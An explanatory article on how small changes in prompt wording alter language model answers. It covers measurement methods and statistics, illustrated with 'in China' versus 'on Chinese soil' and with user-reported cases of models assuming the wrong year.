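# Prompt wording sensitivity in language models: how small changes of phrasing change answers

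## What wording sensitivity is, with "in China" and "on Chinese soil" as the example

Wording sensitivity is how much a language model's answer changes when the prompt, the text a user types in, is phrased differently. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce writing one piece at a time. Two users who want to know the same thing rarely type the same words, and a model that answers one of them correctly may answer the other wrongly. Other changes of wording should change the answer, because they change the question. Researchers study both kinds of change to find out whether a model works out what the user is asking or answers based on the question's resemblance to familiar text.

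### From words to probabilities

Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. A typical tokenizer would cut "in China" into two tokens and "on Chinese soil" into three. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and updates these lists over many layers, so that each list comes to depend on the tokens before it. At the end it has a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. A last step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

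$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete.

Every token of the prompt enters this calculation, so any change of wording, even a misspelling, can change every probability it produces. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) explains that two nearly identical strings can become different token sequences, and that the difference then carries through the whole computation. The user usually notices nothing, because a small shift changes the most likely answer only when the top answers were already close. If the probability of "yes" falls from 97% to 90%, "yes" is still the most likely answer, but the same seven-point drop from 55% to 48% makes "no" the most likely answer if "no" has all the remaining probability.

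Identical prompts can also get different answers because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Anyone who compares two wordings has to separate this sampling variation from the effect of the wording.

One way around this is to look at the model's probabilities instead of having it write an answer. *perturber* (2026), which presents a software library for making small edits to text, gives a few examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers edited only the question, left the answer choices unchanged, and checked which choice the model ranked highest. Each edit was one a real user could make by accident, and a separate model judged that it didn't change the meaning. In these examples, the top-ranked choice changed from the correct one to a wrong one. They were selected because the answer changed, so they show that harmless edits can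 have this effect, but not how often.

### Two ways to go wrong

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to preserve a question's meaning, and so its correct answer. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Ribeiro and colleagues formalized the demand for consistent answers with "invariance tests", which check that a model's output stays the same when an edit preserves the meaning. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in one word or short phrase. The two prompts can be paraphrases, as when "begin" replaces "start", or have opposite answers, as when "after" replaces "before".

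A model is oversensitive when its answer changes although the meaning of the question has not, and undersensitive when its answer stays the same although the meaning has changed. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) contrasted the two in a study of reading comprehension models, which answer questions about a passage of text. Most earlier work had looked for oversensitivity. Welbl and colleagues looked for undersensitivity by searching for alterations to a question that should have changed the model's answer but led it to give the same answer with even higher probability.

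A good reader has to avoid both failings. Avoiding only one is easy, since a program that replied "yes" to everything would never be oversensitive. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures each failing in models that score how well a caption fits an image. Let $s(I,c)$ be the score for image $I$ and its true caption $c$. A paraphrase $c'$ should get the same score, so the first measure, the invariance error, is the average of $|s(I,c) - s(I,c')|$. A caption $c^{\dagger}$ with the wrong object, colour or number should get a lower score, so the second measure is the average of $s(I,c) - s(I,c^{\dagger})$. A model that gave every caption the same score would have an invariance error of zero, and only the second average, also zero, would show that it can't tell true captions from false ones.

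Working systems can be both undersensitive and oversensitive to changes in their input. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found this in programs that grade essays ("overstable" means undersensitive). Two experts in language testing looked at 50 altered essays from each type of test. They agreed perfectly that the overstability samples should score lower, for all but one kind of alteration. For the oversensitivity samples they recommended only a small reduction, since little in the essays had changed. The two failings can also differ in size within the same system. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading comprehension dataset, has a separate subset for each, and its baseline models lost a good deal of accuracy on the over-stability questions and less on the over-sensitivity ones. These programs are much older than today's chatbots and their scores are of historical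 interest, but the reason for testing each failing separately still holds.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which changes keep the meaning. Sometimes this is obvious. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, excluded pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Is X absent?" because their correct answers are opposite. It kept rewordings that shift the framing between presence and absence but leave the question the same. Models changed their answers on 25 to 35% of these, more than on any other kind of paraphrase, while swapping one word for a synonym had the least effect. If some of the rewordings did alter the question slightly, part of that figure may come from models correctly responding to the change in meaning.

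The difficulty is partly that "meaning" covers two things. The literal meaning of a question is what its words express, regardless of what the speaker wants. The intended meaning is what a cooperative listener takes the speaker to be asking in context. The literal meaning of "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" leaves the year open. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* assumes that people will think of the most recent December. They often do, though one reader replied that the title had first made them think of December 2016, and another pointed out that everybody takes "Who attacked America on September 11th?" to be about a much older year. Questions also carry presuppositions, which are things they take for granted. For example, "What was the name of her third child?" presupposes that she had at least three children.

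### The two phrases

No published study appears to have tested changing "in China" to "on Chinese soil" while keeping the rest of the question fixed. The pair therefore illustrates distinctions a careful reader must make, but it is not evidence of how any model answers.

"In China" means within the country, while "on Chinese soil" means on that country's land. English speakers tend to use "soil" in this sense when it matters whose land it is, as with troops, attacks, births and first footsteps.

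None of that changes the answer to "How many giant pandas live in China?" Pandas live on the ground, so the correct number is the same for "on Chinese soil". Whether a panda in a Taipei zoo counts depends on one's view of Taiwan under either wording. "Soil" might suggest a contrast with the pandas that China lends to foreign zoos, but neither wording includes those. A model would be oversensitive if its answers to the two wordings differed by more than sampling variation explains.

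Changing "in China" to "on Chinese soil" makes no difference to a count of pandas, but it should change a count of aircraft. The answer to "How many aircraft are in China at this moment?" includes an airliner cruising over Sichuan, since a country's territory includes the airspace above it. The airliner is not on Chinese soil until it lands. Similarly, a ship anchored in China's territorial waters is in China but not on Chinese soil. A model that gave the same number for both wordings here would be undersensitive.

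The question "Are there foreign troops in China?" is harder. If even one foreign marine guards an embassy in Beijing, the literal answer is yes, and it is still yes if "in China" becomes "on Chinese soil". But "foreign troops on Chinese soil" suggests invasion and violated sovereignty, so someone who uses that phrase is probably not asking about embassy guards. The intended meaning has changed even though the literal meaning hasn't. A model that answered "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second could be making a mistake, or it could be correctly inferring what the asker meant. The safest reply to either wording would mention the guards.

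The correct answer is yes whether you ask if the American embassy in Beijing is "in China" or "on Chinese soil", though a popular belief holds that an embassy is the soil of the country that sent it. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia addressed that belief in June 2017 in *Kathey-Lee Galvin and Blaise Pellegrin v. United States of America* (on FindLaw). Galvin, an American diplomat, was severely injured when the 2010 earthquake destroyed her housing in Haiti. The law ruled out her claim if the harm arose in a foreign country, and she argued that diplomatic housing should not count as one. The court disagreed. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy is "inviolable", so the host country's agents generally need permission to enter, but it is still within the host country's territory. The judges quoted the State Department's manual, which says that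 American missions abroad are not American territory "[d]espite widespread popular belief".

The belief probably grows out of diplomats' real privileges. Diplomats may be exempt from the ordinary means of enforcing local law, but they remain subject to that law, including traffic rules and criminal law, as *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic Premises* (2025) explains. A public U.S. State Department page states that an embassy "belongs to the country it represents", which a reader could easily take as a claim about territory. An earlier page from the same department, which the court also quoted, placed embassies in "the territory of the host state". Models can learn from both kinds of text, and the word "soil" is closer to the wording of the mistaken kind.

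"Is Taipei in China?" has no answer that all parties accept. The government in Beijing claims Taiwan, and a separate government, that of the Republic of China, runs it. "Is Taipei on Chinese soil?" raises the same dispute, so a model that called the matter contested under one wording and settled under the other would need a reason. The Spratly Islands, which Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, use as their opening example, have several claimants, among them China, the Philippines and Vietnam, and "Chinese soil" is as contestable there. (The language of the prompt can matter as well: Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, and *Model Audit* both compare answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese and English.)

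Hong Kong has been under Chinese sovereignty since 1997, but it keeps its own border controls and currency, and people who say "in China" often mean only the mainland. In that narrower sense, a traveller who has spent a night in Hong Kong might truthfully say "I have never been in China". "I have never set foot on Chinese soil" would be harder to defend, because "soil" suggests sovereignty. So the answer may reasonably differ between the two phrases, with "on Chinese soil" covering more than "in China" here and less in the aircraft example.

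### Two accounts, and what each predicts

A model parses a question when it works out the question's meaning from its words and their grammatical relations. Its answer is then some function $f(m(q))$, where $m(q)$ is the meaning of the prompt $q$, so two prompts with the same meaning must get the same answer. A model matches patterns when it answers based on how closely the surface features of $q$ resemble those of familiar texts. In that case, prompts with the same meaning may get different answers, and prompts with different meanings may get the same answer.

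Ordinary test scores do not distinguish the two accounts, since the familiar answer to a familiar question is usually also the right one. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, noted that accuracy was rising fast but that it remained unclear how far the systems understood language. According to a 2017 blog summary of the same title, they added a distracting sentence to the end of a passage, written so as not to contradict the correct answer. A system that parses the passage should ignore the addition. Rewording the question may also help distinguish the two accounts.

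| Change to the question | Parsing predicts | Pattern matching predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: pandas "in China" becomes pandas "on Chinese soil" | The same answer, apart from sampling variation | A different answer wherever the new wording resembles different texts |
| Change of meaning: aircraft "in China" becomes aircraft "on Chinese soil" | A lower number | The same number, if the rest of the question outweighs the new phrase |
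| One word reverses a well-known question | The answer reverses | The well-known answer tends to survive |

Pattern matching predicts that the same model will be oversensitive where a rewording is unusual or loaded, and undersensitive where a question looks almost exactly like a famous one. It also predicts that paraphrases that differ more from the original will change more answers. *DuReader_robust* examined that hypothesis by counting reworded words, and *PSF-Med* reports that the distance between a model's numerical representations of two questions predicts changed answers. This support is weaker than it looks, because a paraphrase that differs more from the original is also more likely to differ in meaning, in which case parsing predicts more changed answers too.

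A single large difference between answers seldom shows why the wording mattered. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* describes asking GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for a one-word answer to whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis. The model gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% when "12th" replaced "7th". The correct answer is the same for both dates, whatever the year. But the attack on Pearl Harbor took place on 7 December 1941, and the paper suggests that the model either guessed that the user meant 1941 and had left out the year, as a cooperative listener might, or was doing "simple pattern-matching". The two probabilities are consistent with both explanations. The difference also did not appear in a newer model, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which gave "yes" a probability of about 50% for both dates.

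A model can parse a question correctly and still answer it wrongly because it holds a false belief, in which case it should give the same wrong answer under every paraphrase. This kind of error can easily look like pattern matching. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether the American embassy in Beijing is in China, but no when asked whether it is on Chinese soil. The word "soil" might have prompted the popular mistake that embassies are foreign territory. But a person who sincerely believes this, and who uses "in China" to mean "somewhere inside its borders", would give the same two answers after understanding both questions. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would also have to ask the model for the general rule about embassies. If it stated the rule correctly and still gave the wrong answer about Beijing, a false belief could no longer explain the error.

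## How a wording effect is measured

To measure a wording effect, a researcher writes several versions of a question, checks that they mean the same thing, runs each version many times, and scores the answers. The researcher then compares how much the scores differ between versions with how much they differ between repeats of the same version. A mistake at any step can produce a false effect or hide a real one.

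### The procedure

Most researchers have a language model write the variants. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, asked models to rephrase each task description by changing its length or adding unnecessary words, and used 30 versions of each. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, translated each question through a chain of languages and back into English. Every chain included Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because their structures are so different from English. They made 500 paraphrases of each question and kept the 50 that differed most from one another.

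To measure the effect of a wording change, a tester has to keep everything else the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants of one question to share the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A tester who replaces "in China" with "on Chinese soil" and also adds "Answer in one word" has changed two things and can't tell which one affected the answer.

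Another model usually checks whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, kept only the paraphrases that model judges accepted as equivalent to the original. Human annotators looked at 1,072 pairs and agreed with the judges on 97 to 98% of them. Even with agreement this high, if 2.5% of accepted paraphrases changed the meaning and were spread randomly across questions, about one question in five would have at least one bad paraphrase among nine.

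The variation between repeated runs depends on a setting called the temperature. The software divides every score $z_w$ by this number before turning the scores into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Even then, in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, one of two runs of the same prompt was correct and the other wrong in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. Researchers who want to imitate ordinary use set the temperature higher and collect many answers. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger used a temperature of 0.6 and collected 100 answers for every combination of wording, text and model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that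 with only one answer per prompt, sampling variation becomes part of the estimated wording effect and can inflate it.

Scoring turns each answer into something comparable, such as yes or no, right or wrong, or a number. Researchers have to decide how to score free-form answers and refusals. Kunievsky and Evans let the models answer freely, had GPT-4o-mini extract a number from each answer, and used the midpoint when an answer gave a range. When a model gives fewer than two valid answers, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats the variation between runs as undefined rather than zero, because otherwise a model that always refused would look perfectly stable.

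### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks a model "Is the American embassy in Beijing in China?" 100 times and gets 90 yes answers. The same question with "on Chinese soil" gets 70. The correct answer is yes to both. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error, which says how much such a difference would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole experiment, is

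$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.055$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 31 points. Zero is well outside this interval, so sampling variation is a poor explanation for the difference. If the tester had run each wording only 10 times and got 9 and 7 yes answers, the same formula, though rough for so few runs, would give an interval of about −14 to 54 points, and the tester could conclude very little.

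One run of each is close to useless. The two wordings would give different answers 34% of the time. But two runs of the *same* wording would also differ, 18% of the time for "in China" and 42% for "on Chinese soil", or 30% on average. The gap between 34% and 30% is small because it equals the square of the difference between the two rates:

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) - \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big] = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

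Faghih and colleagues made this kind of comparison with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered questions from three test sets, with seven wordings of each question and five runs of each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than answers to the same wording did. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it got only about 1% right, so correctness could hardly vary. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. By the formula above, that gap of 10.6 points corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 33 points between the success rates of two wordings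 of a question. A minority of questions with very large differences could account for most of the gap.

### What control pairs add

The interval in the invented example applies to one pair of prompts and one model. Another 10,000 runs of the same two prompts would narrow it but would not show how phrasing affects answers in general. For that, the tester needs more questions and more wordings. Finding out why this pair's results differ requires control pairs, each of which removes one possible cause.

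| Control pair | What a similar drop here would suggest |
|---|---|
| The embassy in Beijing, "in China" and "inside China" | Almost any rewording of this question lowers the number of yes answers |
| The American embassy in Paris, "in France" and "on French soil" | The word "soil" matters, whichever country it is |
| The Forbidden City, "in China" and "on Chinese soil" | The popular belief about embassies is not needed to explain the effect |

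Suppose the Paris questions get 92 and 75 yes answers (also invented). That is a drop of 17 points, compared with 20 for Beijing. The difference between the drops is 3 points, with an interval from about −12 to 18, so there is no good evidence that the mention of China affects the size of the drop. A tester who had run only the Beijing pair might have attributed its drop to political bias.

Li, Papay and Klinger used a similar contrast in their study of how models and people label texts. They sorted changes to the instructions into "neutral" ones, such as synonyms, typos and a reversed list of labels, and "sensitive" ones, such as different labels, added definitions or the words "Respond fast!". They expected people to react much more to the sensitive changes than to the neutral ones, so the neutral changes served as a baseline.

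Testers should also choose their pairs of wordings before they see the answers. If someone tries 20 rewordings that have no effect, on average one will still have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and that result is the one most likely to be shared.

### Measures for many wordings

With more than two wordings, the simplest measure is the spread, the accuracy under the best wording minus that under the worst. Sclar and colleagues used it in their study of prompt formatting. Adding wordings never reduces the spread and often increases it, so a spread over 100 wordings can't fairly be compared with a spread over 10. Many researchers instead report the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, which doesn't have this problem.

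Both figures can miss changes in individual answers. Imagine two questions and two wordings, where the first wording gets only question A right and the second only question B. Accuracy is 50% each time and the spread is zero, yet both answers changed. Worst-case accuracy catches this by counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every wording:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \min_i y_{q,i}$$

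$y_{q,i}$ is 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly under wording $i$, and 0 otherwise. In the hypothetical case, the result is zero. Cao and colleagues built a benchmark around worst-case performance. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that they found even strong models did much worse under their worst prompts, which were often hard to predict.

Faghih and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right under some wordings but not all. For the median model, the share was 55% in TruthfulQA, 37% in MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and 20 to 24% in two mathematics sets and a test of using software tools. It was 6% in SimpleQA, because the models failed most of those questions however they were worded.

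Sampling variation also lowers worst-case accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time, whatever the wording, gets all five of five answers right only 59% of the time. A fair test therefore compares five wordings run once each with one wording run five times. Using five wordings lowered the chance that all five answers were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points and raised the chance that at least one was right by 1.1 to 9.7 points. So a tester who only repeats one prompt will overestimate how reliable the model is for people who word prompts their own way, and underestimate what it can do with the right wording.

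Errica and colleagues designed two measures for tasks in which a model sorts texts into $C$ classes. They average the model's probability for each class $y$ over $Q$ wordings $\rho_i$ of the instructions, while the text $x$ stays the same:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_i)$$

Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} \bar p(y \mid x)\,\ln \bar p(y \mid x)$$

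The measure is 0 when every wording leads to the same class and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over all the classes. A developer can calculate it on unlabelled data because it doesn't depend on the correct class.

The measure works best at a temperature of zero, which Errica and colleagues used. In the embassy example, the average probability of "yes" is 80%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.72. If each wording had produced 80 yes answers, the sensitivity would still be 0.72, even though the wording would have had no effect. At a temperature of zero, each wording gives practically one answer, so nearly all of the entropy comes from the wording.

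Consistency compares two texts, $x$ and $x'$, that belong to the same class:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|\bar p(y \mid x) - \bar p(y \mid x')\big|$$

When sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rewordings cause similar mistakes across the whole class, and a better prompt may fix them all. Low consistency suggests a problem with the classifier.

In a test by Errica and colleagues, Llama 3 70B sorted questions by the type of answer they ask for, and the correct class for a date was "Number". For "When did the Hindenberg crash?" the model chose the correct class under 17 of 30 wordings. When the researchers added to the prompt that questions about dates count as "Number", it got 29 of 30 right. Across the ten most sensitive questions, all about dates, correct answers rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. It was unclear from the original instructions whether a date counts as a number,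 so much of the sensitivity came from an ambiguity in the task, which might have made a human hesitate too.

### Intent, wording and repeated runs

The measures so far mostly detect oversensitivity. Kunievsky and Evans also test whether answers change when the request changes. They say a model understands an intent if its answers have the same distribution for every prompt with that intent and a different distribution for prompts with another intent. The full tables come from a 2025 version of their paper, titled *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*.

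They wrote 15 questions that call for a numerical answer, such as how many 10-foot trucks one should rent to move a given number of boxes. Each question had three intents, which differed in a single detail (150, 500 or 1,000 boxes). Each intent had 50 wordings and each wording got 50 answers, which makes 7,500 answers per question from each model. If $v$ is the answer, $I$ the intent and $p_I$ a wording of that intent, the variance of the answers divides into three parts:

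$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[v \mid I]\big) + E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[v \mid p_I] \mid I)\big] + E_I\big[E[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p_I) \mid I]\big]$$

The terms measure how much the average answer moves with the intent, how much it moves with the wording while the intent stays the same, and how much answers vary between runs of one prompt. Dividing by the total turns them into shares, which the 2025 version calls purpose sensitivity, articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty:

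$$PS + AS + MU = 1$$

A model that parsed every question would have a wording share of zero and an intent share above zero. The averages below are over the 15 questions.

| Model | Intent | Wording | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 5% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 8% | 67% |

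The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learned in training. The intent share rises with size, steeply for Llama and slightly for Gemma, while the wording share does not fall. These figures are not enough to conclude that larger models understand requests better but are just as sensitive to phrasing.

The shares add up to 1, so the intent share can rise just because repeated runs vary less. On the truck question, it was 2% for the 8B model and 81% for the 70B model. But the standard deviation of the answers also fell, from about 58 trucks for the 8B model to about 1.6 for the 70B model, so much of the improvement comes from the larger model not giving wild answers. The intent share also depends on which three values the researchers chose. On a question about travel time to Sydney from different cities, Llama 70B had an intent share of 0.1%, which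 would be reasonable if the cities were about equally far away. On the same question, wording accounted for 38% of the variance in Gemma 27B's answers, so an average of 8% hides some large effects.

A wording effect can be large even when its share of the variance is small. In the invented embassy example, the total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and the wording contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so a difference of 20 points gives a share of 6%, about the same as in the table. Kunievsky and Evans's wording shares could be slightly too high, because an average over 50 runs still contains some random variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), which makes a similar division for right and wrong answers, treats its wording share as an upper bound.

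The result can also depend on what the researchers score. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* reports that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the answers but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. A claim that wording explains some percentage of a model's behaviour therefore means little unless the task and the score are specified.

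### Stable answers that differ between wordings

Repeating one prompt can make a model look more dependable than it is. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to show a real difference between two kinds of tissue. She ran each of two wordings ten times at a temperature of zero, and the lists for each wording were highly stable from run to run.

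To compare the lists for the two wordings, she used the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index between the gene lists was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. For lists of 20 genes, these values correspond to 17, 3 and 20 shared genes. Sampling variation can't explain Gemini's result, since its answers barely varied between runs.

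Gemini's change of answer may not have been a mistake. Riasat introduces the prompts as equivalent, but one called for ranking genes by both the size of their effect and the statistical evidence for it, while the other called for ranking mainly by size and using the evidence only to break ties. She acknowledges in an appendix that these are different objectives. A model that followed both instructions exactly could well have produced two different lists, in which case Gemini's change was appropriate and Claude's identical lists were a sign of undersensitivity. (In another ranking task in the study, none of the 20 gene names that Claude returned in each run were in the table, so its stability isn't worth much here.) Settling the question would require working out the correct list for each instruction and comparing the models' lists with those. The study does show that ten identical answers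 to one prompt don't predict the answer to a slightly different one.

### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers scored answers. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the wording of the instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, also the option labels and the required answer format. They used greedy decoding and scored the results in two ways.

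The usual way to score a model's answers is with fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, the rule compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, not the reply it would write. This can go wrong when a template requires a reply such as "I have chosen option B", because the model would not start that reply with a bare option. For questions about stories, the rule counts matching words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". The alternative was to give another model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and ask whether the reply matched the correct answer.

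On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of models also varied less between templates. A rank correlation is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the order still depended a good deal on the template.

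Two results suggest that the judge wasn't hiding real differences by marking too leniently. On a mathematics benchmark, where the fixed rule could recognize equivalent expressions, the rule and the judge gave almost the same results. Three students also marked 3,600 answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judge, though less so on questions about stories. Hua and colleagues tested two older models as well, Llama 2 7B and an early Mistral 7B. The judge reduced the measured variation for them too, so the reduction isn't explained by newer models being less sensitive to wording.

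The students' marks also show that some sensitivity remained. They covered 50 questions from each benchmark, each with 12 answers from one model. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. Correctness changed with the template for the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy can hide such changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, but they matter to a person who asks one question. Some of the changes may be noise, because each template got only one answer per question and greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable.

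The objection is convincing for studies that reworded the instructions or the answer format and then scored with option probabilities or strict matching. The answers in those studies need rescoring before anyone treats large swings in accuracy as facts about models. But the objection doesn't account for the results of Faghih and colleagues, who used model judges for open questions and still found more disagreement between wordings than between repeats, or for the gene lists, which contain either the same names or different ones. Hua and colleagues never reworded the questions themselves, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when "in China" becomes "on Chinese soil".

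Scoring could still distort the result for that pair. Suppose the word "soil" makes a model more likely to begin with "Technically, the embassy is Chinese territory, but …", and the scoring program counts only replies that begin with "yes". The program would record fewer yes answers even if every reply were correct. The tester should read the 30 replies that didn't count as yes before trusting the 20-point difference.

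## Single questions that users have tested

Users who get a strange answer from a chatbot often post it online, and other users then try the question themselves. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking GPT-4.1 for one-word answers to that question and to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. GPT-4.1 answered yes to both. It answered "Enslaved" when asked for the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June, and "Adolf Hitler" when asked who ruled Germany on the 7th of December. Someone asking in autumn 2025 would normally have meant December 2024, when Obama had been out of office for almost eight years and Olaf Scholz was chancellor of Germany.

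Sampling variation doesn't explain these answers, because GPT-4.1 usually gave them a probability close to 100%. The questions worked equally well with other months in place of December and with George Washington in place of Obama. The author says the questions weren't cherry-picked, except to some extent the one about Germany.

*An Annotation Scheme for Reichenbach's Verbal Tense Structure* (2012) explains that when a month or date is given without a year, a listener finds the year from a reference time, which earlier sentences usually supply. When there are no earlier sentences, people fall back on the present. *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces To Temporal Databases*, a 1996 thesis about putting English questions to databases, says that "January" alone then most probably means January of the current year. A model that receives only the question isn't told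 the current date.

The author also compared several models, though not systematically. GPT-4o usually guessed the way a person would, and GPT-4.1 usually didn't. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting that keeps its reasoning before answering short, gave the human answer even less often than GPT-4.1. But it was also much more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?", and the author agreed with a reader that this was the best kind of reply. Its low rate of human answers therefore doesn't mean it was worse at these questions.

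The requested length also affected the answer. When the author asked for a single sentence about Alabama instead of a single word, GPT-4.1 typically described segregation and the Jim Crow laws that enforced it. "Enslaved" implies a date before the end of the Civil War in 1865, while the sentences imply one decades later. The word limit didn't force this difference, since "segregated" is also one word. The sentences also misleadingly began with "In June", as if June had been special.

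### Why the models chose an old year

One explanation in the post is that training text often lacks a date. People who read "in June" in an online comment can see when someone wrote it, but a model trained on the bare text can't tell which June the writer meant. The author questioned this explanation because GPT-4o presumably learned from the same kind of text and did better.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models learn something about the current date from undated text. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year. For 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, that year differed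 from the end date of the training text by 0.85 years on average. These models therefore had a fairly accurate boundary between past and future, but they might still fail to use it when a question names no year.

*Set the Clock* (2024) comes closer to that situation. It describes a set of questions covering 2020 to 2023 whose answers changed over time, and reports that models placed them in time "chaotically". Models therefore had trouble with undated questions before GPT-4.1, although an answer a few years out of date is a much milder error than an answer about 1941.

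The post also cites an argument from OpenAI that standard training and testing reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. This could explain why GPT-4.1 answers instead of asking which year the user means, but the author acknowledged that it doesn't explain why the model guesses 1941 rather than last year. One reader added that an instruction to answer in one word makes it hard for the model to ask.

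A reader's suggestion explains the choice of year. "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" looks like a question from an American history exam, where a student would answer "Hitler" because Germany and 7 December mostly appear together in writing about the Second World War. The reader speculated that newer models get more of their training from automated graders, and that asking for a one-word answer makes a prompt look like an automatically graded test.

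GPT-5's reasoning on the Alabama question, which the same reader posted, supports this. The reasoning mentions the census of 1 June 1860, which listed people as free or slave, and suggests that the question might come from a trivia dataset or a crossword, before settling on "enslaved". If that reasoning really led to the answer, GPT-5 identified that the year was missing and searched for one that would make sense of "June". Its mistake was then about who would ask the question, not about the grammar.

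The remaining explanation is that models read the question as a logician might. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Links For October 2025*, a widely read list of links, passed on the mammoth example with this explanation. If $A(d)$ means that mammoths were alive in December $d$, and $d^*$ is the most recent December, a person hears the question as "is $A(d^*)$ true?" The logical reading is

$$\exists d\; A(d),$$

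which is true if mammoths were alive in any December at all. The author of the original post speculated that training on mathematics and code might encourage this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning fits it closely. Gemini concluded that the question was whether the species had overlapped with December. When the author challenged this, the alternative it offered was the final December before the mammoths died out, and it never considered last December. Software designers have also chosen such a reading on purpose. The database system in the 1996 thesis took a past-tense verb to refer to any past time, so a question about who "was" personnel manager covered everyone who had ever held the job.

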